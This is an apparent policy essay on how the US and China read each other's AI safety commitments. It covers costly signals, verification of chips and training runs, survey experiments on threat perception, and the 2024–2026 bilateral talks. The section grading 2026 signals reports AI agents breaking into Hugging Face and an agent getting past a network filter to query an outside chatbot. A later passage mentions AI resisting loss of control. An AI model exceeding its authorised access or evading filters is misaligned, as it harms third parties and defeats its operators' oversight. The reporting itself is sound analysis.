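On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. It had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that became the centre of a huge secret weapons programme.

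Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They thought the Americans were only hiding their programme better. In the calculation above, this means they believed that an insincere American government would also have renounced the weapons publicly, because doing so would help hide a continuing programme.

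Moscow had some grounds for doubting that the United States had given up biological weapons. The United States continued its defensive research, which looks much like the early stages of weapons research. It also gave up less than it seemed to. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. And in 2000 Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If so, the FBI was undermining the credibility of its own government's commitment.

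Alibek joined the Soviet programme in 1975, after the leaders had decided to expand it, so his account is good evidence of what its scientists believed but not of why the leaders made that decision. They may simply have seen a chance to get ahead in a field that the Americans had left. It was also convenient for the scientists to doubt that the Americans had left it, because their own work broke a treaty.

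In December 1991, 22 years after the United States renounced biological weapons, Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet inspection team. He wrote that he found no sign of a weapons programme there, and he left the Soviet programme soon afterwards.

### Grading the signals of 2026

OpenAI's pauses were probably the most expensive acts of restraint by any AI company that year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in August. OpenAI said its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

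The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tool access until it was confident in its safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

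OpenAI's pause in training was more than a promise, because the company lost time to its competitors. But a company that cared only about profit might have done much of the same. OpenAI had legal trouble to fear after its agents attacked another firm, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A reader who gives OpenAI a 40 percent chance of being safety-minded, and who thinks that 70 percent of safety-minded companies and 50 percent of others would have paused in its position, should raise that chance to about 48 percent. Outsiders also had to take the company's word that the training had stopped.

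OpenAI's disclosure of the September incident may be better evidence than the pause. Hugging Face had announced the July attack before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept that quiet. It could more easily have said nothing about the September incident, in which a single agent questioned a chatbot, and a company that wanted only to look safe would have been tempted to stay silent.

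None of this gives Beijing strong evidence about Washington, though some Chinese readers may treat it as such. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, to American state power. Readers who make that link may also attribute a company's restraint to the state, and then feel cheated when the company resumes.

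A company chooses which safety tests to run and which results to publish, so even an insincere one can readily publish good scores. Unflattering results are more convincing. DeepSeek's admission that its models were easier to jailbreak than comparable ones is good evidence that it reports its tests honestly, though not that it will act on the results. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the public. This went further than DeepSeek's admission because withholding the model meant losing sales.

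Releasing a model's weights is fairly good evidence that a company isn't hiding the model, but poor evidence that it restrains dangerous ones. Open weights let a rival's scientists test the model themselves, which makes any claim about that model easy to check. They also let anyone remove the model's safeguards, and Patell and Guest cite research showing that this is cheap. Release can look like an ideal costly signal because the company gives away something valuable and can never take it back, but a company in second place also gains users this way, whatever it thinks about safety. Chinese officials who offer open models as proof of goodwill and Americans who call them reckless are partly answering different questions, the first about openness and the second about restraint.

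*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests a signal governments have hardly used. Washington could pay to repair security flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese hospitals and banks run much of the same code, so they would benefit too, though Beijing still couldn't tell how many flaws Washington kept secret.

### Messages meant for someone else

Most statements about AI safety are addressed to someone other than the rival country. At the end of September, a few days after OpenAI announced its broadest pause, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. When a company says a model is too dangerous to release, a regulator may be reassured that the company is careful, while an investor may mainly conclude that it has built something extraordinarily powerful.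 An official in Beijing can encounter both readings and has no easy way of knowing which one the company intended.

CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other countries. A six-week delay that is a serious loss to a company racing a local competitor may look trivial to a ministry that plans in five-year periods.

Aggressive talk for voters causes the opposite mistake. Suppose 95 percent of insincere presidents and 80 percent of sincere ones would boast of leading the world in AI, because voters like to hear it. A foreign reader who knows this and thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a president is sincere should lower it only to 0.36 after a boast. A reader who knows little about American elections might assume that just 30 percent of sincere presidents would boast, and would lower it to 0.17. American readers of Chinese speeches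 written for Party audiences can make the same error. To avoid it, readers need to understand the other country's politics, and the sender can't give them that understanding by spending more.

A believable statement about values can still fail to reassure a rival. CSET examines American statements about "democratic AI", which tie the technology to human rights and privacy. By making them, Washington risks offending partners who don't share those values and being accused of hypocrisy. Those risks make the statements believable as statements about democracy, but a Chinese official who fully believes them may conclude that the United States wants an AI order that excludes China.

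Even reassurance addressed to Beijing can backfire. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in special access programmes. Patell and Guest consider a public rule that the United States would use AI-derived weapons in these programmes only in response to aggression. They point out that such a rule could also suggest that new weapons of this kind are coming.

### Checking instead of paying

A government that can inspect a rival has less need to guess what an insincere one would do. The suspicious state described earlier thought 50 percent of insincere governments would admit inspectors. If the inspectors would catch half of those governments cheating, and would never accuse an honest one, only 25 percent of insincere governments would pass. The state's belief that a rival that passed was sincere would then be 28/43, or 0.65, which is enough for restraint, and the rival would not have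 to give up any more than before.

The physical parts of AI are the easiest to check. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and a building full of them needs a power supply that is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and measure their electricity use. Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to verify their commitments mostly by tracking the use of computing power.

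The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 has been recommended as a model for verifying AI commitments. That August, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They were comparing methods for checking whether a test stayed within the 150-kiloton limit that their governments had agreed in 1974 but did not ratify until 1990. The United States and China could similarly invite each other to measure a training run whose size they had announced. However, an undeclared training run would not produce the seismic waves that make a nuclear test detectable from thousands of kilometres away.

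A rival can partly check test results. Checking is easy when a model's weights are open, but for a closed model an outside tester needs the company's permission and some assurance that the model being tested is the one the company uses. A good result is also limited evidence, because testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has.

Patell and Guest explain that, to be sure a rival had built no AI capable of overpowering it, a government would have to establish that the AI systems it knows about lack the ability or the inclination to do so. It would also have to establish that the rival has no powerful systems it does not know about. Nobody can yet verify either condition with confidence. The methods for examining known systems are still immature, and the owner could retrain a harmless model to be dangerous after the inspectors left. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking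 a large share of a country's chips.

Hardware that enforces limits on chip use might eventually help, but in 2025 its designers thought it could still need several years of work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the means to jointly halt dangerous AI development. Even they list as open questions which computing power governments would have to monitor after a halt and how to ensure that known chips aren't secretly violating it.

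Checking would also expose things both governments want to hide. A thorough inspection might give away a model's weights or the methods that produced it, which is why Chinese experts fear joint testing as a form of espionage. A full count of Chinese chips would show which companies had obtained American ones in breach of export rules. A full list of American data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them. Inspectors could learn something about making pathogens from the detailed results of a test on them.

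A government can reduce these risks by telling inspectors less. They might learn only the total number of chips at a site, or whether a model passed an agreed test, without seeing the answers. But they would then catch fewer cheats. In the example above, if inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, 45 percent of insincere governments would go undetected and the rival's belief that the government is sincere would be 0.51, barely enough for the rival to show restraint.

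### Restraint by the leading state

Testing and inspection may reassure Beijing that American AI is under control, but some Chinese officials are more worried about what Washington would do with it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not threaten that rival's survival, which they call "trampling", even if AI gave it the power to do so. They think this reassurance would serve American interests, since a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that power. They do not ask the United States to slow down.

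The promise is hard to believe because the circumstances would change so much. A government that respects its neighbours while they can hurt it may behave differently once they can't. Its aims may also change, because voters elect someone else or because power corrupts the people who have it.

Sunk costs cannot show a rival that the leading state is restrained, as the model in the paper's appendix illustrates. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 points in a preventive war, and that dominating its rival would be worth 100 points to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would give up as many as 20 points to avoid the war. An aggressive state would give up as many as 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. It can therefore match any sacrifice a restrained state would make.

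Tying hands works in the model if a state that breaks its promise loses at least 100 points. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it. The rival never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to, since neither kind would gain by attacking.

A penalty large enough to make a dominant state keep its safety commitments is hard to find. Such a state has little to fear from foreign disapproval, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

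Patell and Guest consider a deposit, which is a reducible cost, a type of signal that did well in Quek's experiment. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might retake them by force, but it would then have to strike both the host and the rival at once. The size of the deposit would also be hard to set, because an amount that Congress could accept today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest admit that an American government is very unlikely to agree to anything like this at present.

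Their nearer-term proposals are modest. Congress could require a president to consult it before a first strike. At present, a president can begin limited military action without congressional approval, report it within 48 hours and continue for 60 days. AI companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave, although training does not always make models follow those documents. They think any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough.

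They might be enough because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the worst. Suppose being trampled would be twice as bad for Beijing as fighting a preventive war. It would then attack only if it thought trampling more likely than not. Say it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give any country the power to trample others, a 70 percent chance that the United States would gain it first, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then use it. Multiplying these gives a 21 percent chance of being trampled, well below the 50 percent threshold for war to look worthwhile.

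If progress in AI removed the first two doubts, the figure would rise to 60 percent without any change in American intentions. Washington would then have to bring Beijing's estimate of those intentions below 50 percent just when its promises were hardest to believe. Washington could more easily pass a law on first strikes, or build a record of keeping smaller promises, while both sides are still unsure what AI can do.

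## What surveys and experiments show about threat perception

The earlier calculations used invented numbers for how much one government trusts another. To measure that trust, researchers would have to question policymakers in Washington and Beijing, who are hard to reach and have reasons not to be candid. Most studies instead survey the public or collect what officials and experts say openly.

### What a direct test would need

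To find out whether American decision-makers misread China's AI commitments, researchers could ask them in confidence, for example, how many of the seventeen Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 pledge test whether their models can help with biological weapons. They could then compare the answers with what the companies do. Chinese officials would answer matching questions about American companies. An "I don't know" option would let researchers distinguish respondents who lack information from those who are mistaken.

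The comparison is hard because outsiders can't see the companies' private test records. The best available check on Beijing's intentions might be what Chinese officials say in confidence, though even then they might not tell the truth.

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and four co-authors compared what 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite believed about public opinion with the answers of 13,687 members of the public. In the surveys, which ran from 2004 to 2024, the elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If specialists can misjudge their own citizens, whose views pollsters publish, they can presumably misjudge a rival's AI laboratories too.

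More than a decade ago, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey* questioned elites and the public in both countries. Most respondents were not hawkish towards the other country. The survey was not about AI, and none of the studies below tests decision-makers' perceptions of AI commitments against a benchmark.

### Seeing it from the other side

Jervis argued that governments don't notice how threatening they look. The natural advice is to take the other side's perspective, which Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024) with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Both publics showed signs of the thinking that drives a security dilemma. According to one summary of the study, this was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents. Another summary, on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty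 members* page, doesn't rank the two countries, so the difference between them is less certain than the shared pattern.

Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies respondents preferred, but it often led them to favor escalation over cooperation. It can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. For example, an American who imagines being a Chinese official facing chip limits might decide that he would never accept second place, conclude that China must be racing in secret, and therefore want tighter limits.

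The experiment measured policy preferences, and someone can come to favour a tougher policy because he understands a rival better. He would be right to favour it if the deterrence model describes the rival correctly.

According to Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, Kertzer and his co-authors found that perspective-taking could make people respond more or less aggressively to the same action, depending on what they already believed about the adversary.

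The preprint *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, reanalyses data from Chinese and American experiments and finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. A study that found the opposite would not necessarily conflict with it, because the average effect may depend on how respondents already see the rival. In a hypothetical example, half of all respondents favour escalation at first. Perspective-taking lowers support to 35 percent among those who think the rival is frightened and raises it to 60 percent among those who think it is aggressive. If 60 in 100 respondents think the rival is frightened, total support falls from 50 to 45 percent. If only 30 do, it rises to 52.5 percent. Perspective-taking would then work worst on officials who already regard the rival as aggressive, whom its advocates most want to reach.

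Reminding people of reassuring facts may not help much either. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear increases the other's. None of the four appeared to reduce threat perceptions easily.

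This suggests that a better explanation of American or Chinese policy may not be enough to reassure the other side. It provides less evidence about Jervis's claim that a clear difference between offence and defence would nearly abolish the security dilemma, because a short prompt doesn't change any weapons. Inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would give officials new evidence, whereas the prompt was only a reminder.

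### Trying hard and guessing wrong

Perspective-taking can also fail because people imagine the wrong perspective. Landau-Wells measured how often this happens in an experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half rated how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration, scoring it on nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer.

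Landau-Wells treated each set of answers as a point in space and drew a boundary around the points of respondents who were at least moderately worried. A guess inside the boundary counted as accurate. She also scored 500 samples of randomly generated answers to see how well someone could do with no effort.

On average, people guessed what worried people think better than chance, but only because of those who also believed the issue was dangerous. Guesses from people who saw little danger fell inside the boundary less often than random answers did. Their misses were closer to it than random misses, which suggests that they were trying but had the wrong idea of what worried people think. Sharing a party or an ideology with the worried people mattered less than sharing their belief about danger. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly improve the guesses.

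If the same holds for AI, an American who considers chip limits harmless will struggle to see why they frighten Chinese officials, however hard he tries. A Chinese official who thinks loss of control is a distant problem will have similar trouble understanding American warnings about it. The experts who attend unofficial talks may understand each other well mainly because they share a worry. These are extrapolations, since the participants were all guessing about people in their own country and no adversary was trying to mislead them, so judging a foreign rival is probably harder.

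The design would suit a study of AI. Chinese officials could rate the dangers they see in American AI while American officials guessed the ratings, and then the two groups could swap roles. Researchers would have to assume the ratings were honest, but they would not need access to anyone's models.

Culture may add to the difficulty. Abbe (2026) reviews experiments in which Americans explained behaviour by a person's character, while East Asians gave more weight to circumstances. American observers assumed that a speaker believed the position he argued for, even when he was paid to argue for it. An American with this habit might mistake a Chinese spokesperson's official line for personal conviction, or assume that every Communist Party member is a true believer, when some joined to advance their careers.

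Much of this evidence comes from Korea and Japan, and the differences may be smaller than they look. Abbe also cites a 2024 comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks that found very few differences. In her account, both sides share the failure of empathy that Jervis described.

### What experts and officials say in public

Public statements are easier to obtain than survey answers from officials. Wasil and Durgin compared Chinese and American statements about extreme AI risks. They first searched in Chinese for the usual term for artificial general intelligence, and the results led them to further search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized government officials and scholars at institutions that regularly advise the government. For American statements, they focused on policymakers and people testifying to government bodies.

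Concerns in the two countries overlapped most on loss of control. Fang Binxing, a Chinese network security specialist, wrote that AI systems might harm humans to protect themselves. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Senate committee that an AI given the wrong goal might resist losing control of its own operation. Experts from both countries also signed joint statements. In one, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

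The two sets of statements differed on political content, as the Chinese standards would suggest, and on international cooperation. China's Global AI Governance Initiative said that no country should be left behind, whereas a bill in the US Senate called for common standards with "like-minded countries". Both texts call for cooperation, but an American could read the Chinese position as a bid for influence, and a Chinese reader could see the American one as an attempt to exclude China.

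Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged the risks, and the two samples they compared aren't quite alike. Many of the Chinese statements come from scientists and technical standards, while several of the American ones come from members of Congress. The collection dates from 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's AI order and before Xi spoke openly about loss of control.

Public statements about China can also be more hawkish than the speaker's private beliefs. *Under Pressure*, a draft paper by Cerny and Truex (2024), reports on more than 50 interviews and a survey experiment with nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals. The respondents' opinions on China were noticeably diverse, but many described "groupthink" or "hawkflation", a tendency for talk about China to grow more hawkish, and about a quarter reported professional pressure. Cerny told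 The Wire China that because everyone uses more confrontational language, people may seem more confrontational than they are.

A Chinese analyst who judges American opinion by speeches and think-tank reports will probably overestimate how hostile it is. An American who reads Chinese publications faces a similar problem, and censorship makes it worse. But private opinion isn't always milder, because diplomats may be more polite in public than in private.

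Private documents are better evidence, though they usually become public long after the decisions. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* analyses Cold War papers in the State Department's published record of American foreign policy. It finds that American officials felt more threatened by the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong when they felt their own country was stronger. Experiments in the United States and China also found that feeling powerful makes people perceive more threat.

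If AI works like the other kinds of power Pomeroy studied, a longer lead might make people in Washington more anxious, and China's progress could do the same in Beijing. Many people would expect the opposite, including those in Washington who told Qian that a longer lead would make slowing down more comfortable.

### How Chinese respondents see the United States and AI

The most detailed recent Chinese survey is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. It collected 2,000 valid responses online in July and September 2025, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. Asked which statements about American strategy they agreed with, 79 percent of respondents chose "attempting to contain China's development and rise". Only 13 percent thought the United States wanted healthy competition, and 15 percent thought it wanted cooperation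 for common prosperity. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some respondents evidently chose more than one statement.

The question did not distinguish American safety proposals from the chip controls, and "containment" describes the chip controls fairly well but mostly doesn't fit the proposals. The 79 percent therefore doesn't measure how many people misread American AI commitments, and many respondents may never have heard of any.

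The survey also asked how threatening 17 security problems were to China, on a scale where 5 meant very high.

| Problem | Average score | Rank among 17 |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 1 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 3 |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 | 5 |
| AI in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 7 |
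| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI | 2.86 | 13 |

Respondents worried more about losing access to technology than about losing control of it. This fits Chan's account, in which Chinese policymakers regard the crisis Americans warn about as distant. The scores are close together, though, and even the problem ranked thirteenth scores near the middle of the scale. The published percentages behind the scores also add up to nearly 103% in every row, so small differences deserve little weight.

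Students at China's two leading universities were optimistic about AI as well. In April 2024, China Brief's *Survey* asked 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Some of these students may advise the government one day, but their answers are more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents, surveyed from 25 April to 16 June 2025, saw the United States as a friend. Yet a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment in its approach to Washington, even though they disliked American containment of China. Over the same dates, NORC asked 1,002 people what had contributed most to China's economic outlook. American economic restrictions came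 first with only 21 percent, just ahead of youth unemployment at 19 percent.

Opinion of the United States also seems fairly easy to change. CISS showed some respondents news reports on trade before asking them to rate the country out of 100.

| News shown first | Average rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| None | 40.67 |
| Positive | 48.05 |
| Neutral | 49.82 |
| Negative | 35.27 |

Neutral reports improved the rating by about nine points, slightly more than positive ones did. If CISS divided its respondents equally, each group had about 500 people, and the small gap between neutral and positive reports could be chance. The nine-point gain is less likely to be. Neutral information may help more than Bell and Quek's results suggest, but the two studies measured different things, and a person can feel warmer towards the United States after reading about trade and still believe that it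 threatens China.

Trends are harder to establish. CISS's score for how favourably respondents saw the United States rose from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025, but the centre had added neutral answers to some questions and had to adjust the older figures. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports that Chinese feeling towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025.

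### Asking political questions in China

Chinese respondents have reason to wonder who will see their answers, so some who doubt the government's view of the United States may repeat it anyway. That would raise the figure for containment. They probably have less reason to hide a fear of uncontrolled AI, since officials express that fear too.

List experiments are one way to protect respondents. Researchers show one group three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The United States is trying to contain China." Suppose the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.0. The difference implies that about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed a personal answer. If 79 percent agreed when asked directly, the gap would suggest that some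 people were repeating the official line.

Who runs the survey also matters. Foreign organisations have to work through licensed Chinese firms, and some questions may never get approval. CISS promises an "unfiltered" picture of Chinese opinion, but one of its tasks is to explain China's policy positions abroad. That is a reason to give the most weight to findings that don't flatter Beijing, such as CISS's report that respondents saw institutional barriers as the greatest obstacle to China's rise. It is not evidence that CISS altered any results, which are broadly consistent with the low share of Chinese respondents who told Kafura and colleagues that the United States was a friend.

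Even when respondents answer honestly, surveys of the Chinese public are weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. Most respondents learn about other countries from news and social media, which the state controls or censors, so their answers partly reflect what the leadership wants them to hear.

### Would talk of a race change support for AI rules?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States, to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because each feature varied separately, the researchers could estimate its effect on people's choices.

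Across all seven countries, proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The American preference for safety was among the strongest. In the Chinese sample, safety also won more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time.

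The American and Chinese publics both preferred government control of AI to control by companies. Chinese respondents favoured national rules over international ones and Americans had no clear preference, whereas people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Neither public, then, showed strong demand for joint US-China regulation. But most Americans want safety put first, so a Chinese observer who takes Trump's enthusiasm for winning the AI race as the American view would be misreading them.

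The proposals did not mention a race, and respondents learned nothing about the other country's safety work. An American who preferred safety in this experiment might change their mind after hearing that "the Chinese won't pause", as Bessent put it.

A follow-up could test this by randomly assigning respondents to read a short text saying that the other country was racing to build superintelligence, one about the safety tests its companies had run, both, or neither. If reading about the tests restored support for safety rules among people who had also read about the race, it would be worth giving the public better information. If it made no difference, people might be assuming that a state determined to win would run such tests anyway.

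### From the public to governments

Kertzer examined 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that scholars had exaggerated the differences between them. Experiments on the public are therefore more relevant to governments than one might expect, given that officials know more and have more time to think about foreign policy. However, the evidence covers many subjects and does not test how Chinese officials judge American AI.

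Governments also decide in groups, but groups don't seem to correct individual mistakes very well. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to see intent behind what others do and to value a proposal less because a rival made it. The second bias could lead Beijing to undervalue a sound American proposal on AI testing, or Washington to undervalue a Chinese one. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less after new information. The costly signals discussed earlier may therefore persuade a committee less than they would persuade a member deciding alone.

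Haste probably makes misperception worse. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue from four studies, including an experiment with time pressure, that people favour the deterrence model when they rely on intuition and diplomacy when they think carefully. An official who has ten minutes to judge a break-in by a foreign AI agent is more likely to see it as an attack than one who has a week.

Public opinion can constrain leaders even if they don't share it. Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found in a 2015 survey experiment, summarised by HKU, that Chinese respondents approved more of a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute if he gave certain reasons, such as the harm conflict would do to China's development. Approval fell below the baseline if he backed down under American military threats. Similarly, research on the trade war found that Beijing could make a retreat more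 popular by presenting it as a win, but that American claims to have won could undermine this effect, even if the Americans were the ones backing down.

Neither experiment was about AI, but they suggest that Chinese leaders would find it easier to accept limits on AI as their own decision than as something Washington had forced on them with chip controls. If an American president announced such limits as a victory, Beijing might find them harder to keep.

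Former officials are easier to survey than serving ones. In December 2025, CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* questioned 79 China experts and former US government officials about relations with China. The survey had sections on trade, diplomacy and military affairs, but none devoted to AI. A similar panel could answer questions about Chinese AI safety commitments at little cost.

| Study | Population | What it measured | What it cannot show about governments |
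|---|---|---|---|
| Kertzer, Brutger and Quek | Chinese and American publics | Security-dilemma thinking and the effect of perspective-taking on policy preferences | Whether officials react in the same way, or judge AI commitments correctly |
| Bell and Quek | Chinese and American publics, 2020 and 2023 | Whether four reminders reduce threat perceptions | How officials would respond to real inspections or restraint |
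| Landau-Wells | 839 people in the United States | Accuracy in guessing why others feel threatened | How well officials judge a foreign rival |
| *The Damocles Delusion* | Cold War officials' papers and experiments in several countries | Whether feeling powerful raises perceived threat | Whether a lead in AI has this effect |
| Wasil and Durgin | Selected public statements by experts and officials | Which AI risks people in each country acknowledge | How common these views are, or what officials say in private |
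| Cerny and Truex | Nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals | Views on China and pressure to sound hawkish | What Chinese officials believe, or whether American views are accurate |
| CISS | 2,000 people in mainland China, 2025 | Views of American strategy and of security threats | What the Chinese leadership thinks of American safety commitments |
| Kafura and colleagues | Chinese public, 2025 | Feelings towards the United States and preferred policy | Why Beijing trusts or distrusts a particular promise |
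| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people in seven countries, 2025 | Preferences for different kinds of AI regulation | Whether governments will follow public opinion, or how a race changes it |

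## How the official talks were understood, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Few serving officials answer surveys about a rival government, but they do meet their counterparts, and both governments then publish accounts of the meeting. In November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold talks on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed to seriously want an emergency line for AI between Beijing and Washington. The two governments agreed to create one almost three years later.

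### Geneva, May 2024

The first round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

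In its official account, China said that both sides recognised risks as well as opportunities in AI, asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, and recorded a stern protest against American restrictions. In its own account, the United States said that its officials had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". A Chinese official in the room therefore heard the same delegation warn of a shared danger and accuse his government of misusing AI on the same day, and he may well have taken the warning as a cover for the accusation.

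Neither official account mentions anyone being dismissive, but readouts seldom do. The attendees were speaking two years later, when they had reason to explain why the meeting had achieved so little.

If the Chinese side did call the danger academic, the reason is unclear. Sullivan thinks the view was sincere, because Chinese leaders were mainly interested in spreading AI through the economy and found talk of losing control rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed. The makeup of the Chinese delegation may also have mattered. Its leader was a Foreign Ministry official responsible for relations with North America, while several of China's best-known computer scientists had already warned publicly about AI escaping human control. Any American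 who left Geneva believing that "the Chinese" didn't take the danger seriously was generalising from one delegation.

Americans who had come to discuss runaway AI could also easily misread the Chinese complaint about chips as a change of subject. Export controls were the most important thing Washington was doing about Chinese AI, and Sullivan had said that the United States needed as large a lead as possible, so Chinese diplomats could hardly have avoided raising the controls.

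### Lima, and a long pause

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to slow its AI programme, and as far as anyone knows, neither had planned to give the decision to a machine. Neither side therefore appears to have given anything up, but the agreement addressed a specific fear in a single sentence. The White House published that sentence, and Chinese scholars have since cited it as a consensus, so the two sides at least agree on what was promised.

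Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found them not very interested. He is a Democrat describing his Republican successors, so his account may be partisan, but the talks did lapse. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that formal discussions with China on AI governance had almost no support among American policymakers, who believed the winner of the AI race would take everything.

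### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only selected organisations use it, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One senior official said the White House wanted such a channel but had not decided how formal it should be. Around the time of the summit, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue.

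Mythos explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's. Zhao Hai and Fu Ying had called for talks in January and February, before most people had heard of the model. Its release showed officials in Washington that AI had become dangerous. Officials in Beijing also learned from it that an American company had something close to a cyberweapon that China lacked. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A government in that position may want talks mostly to learn what Washington intends to do with its lead.

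Beijing may also want something in return. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind and obtains easier terms, as Washington now believes happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. An American negotiator who remembers this will be suspicious when Chinese officials say their laboratories are short of chips. But the laboratories are short of chips, and the negotiator would be wrong to treat the claim as false because it also helps China bargain.

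### Two texts from September

On 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested a system for warning each other of AI incidents, that the two sides did not discuss chip controls, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) credits both countries with the idea in its headline. Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", which implied that China ranked second.

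Four days later China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It was the first only within the trade talks, because diplomats had already held the Geneva round. Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States. Trade officials know each other well and can get quick answers from their leaders. But they spend most of their time trading concessions, which is a poor way to discuss whether a model can escape its operators' control.

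After the presidents met, each government published its own list of results.

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

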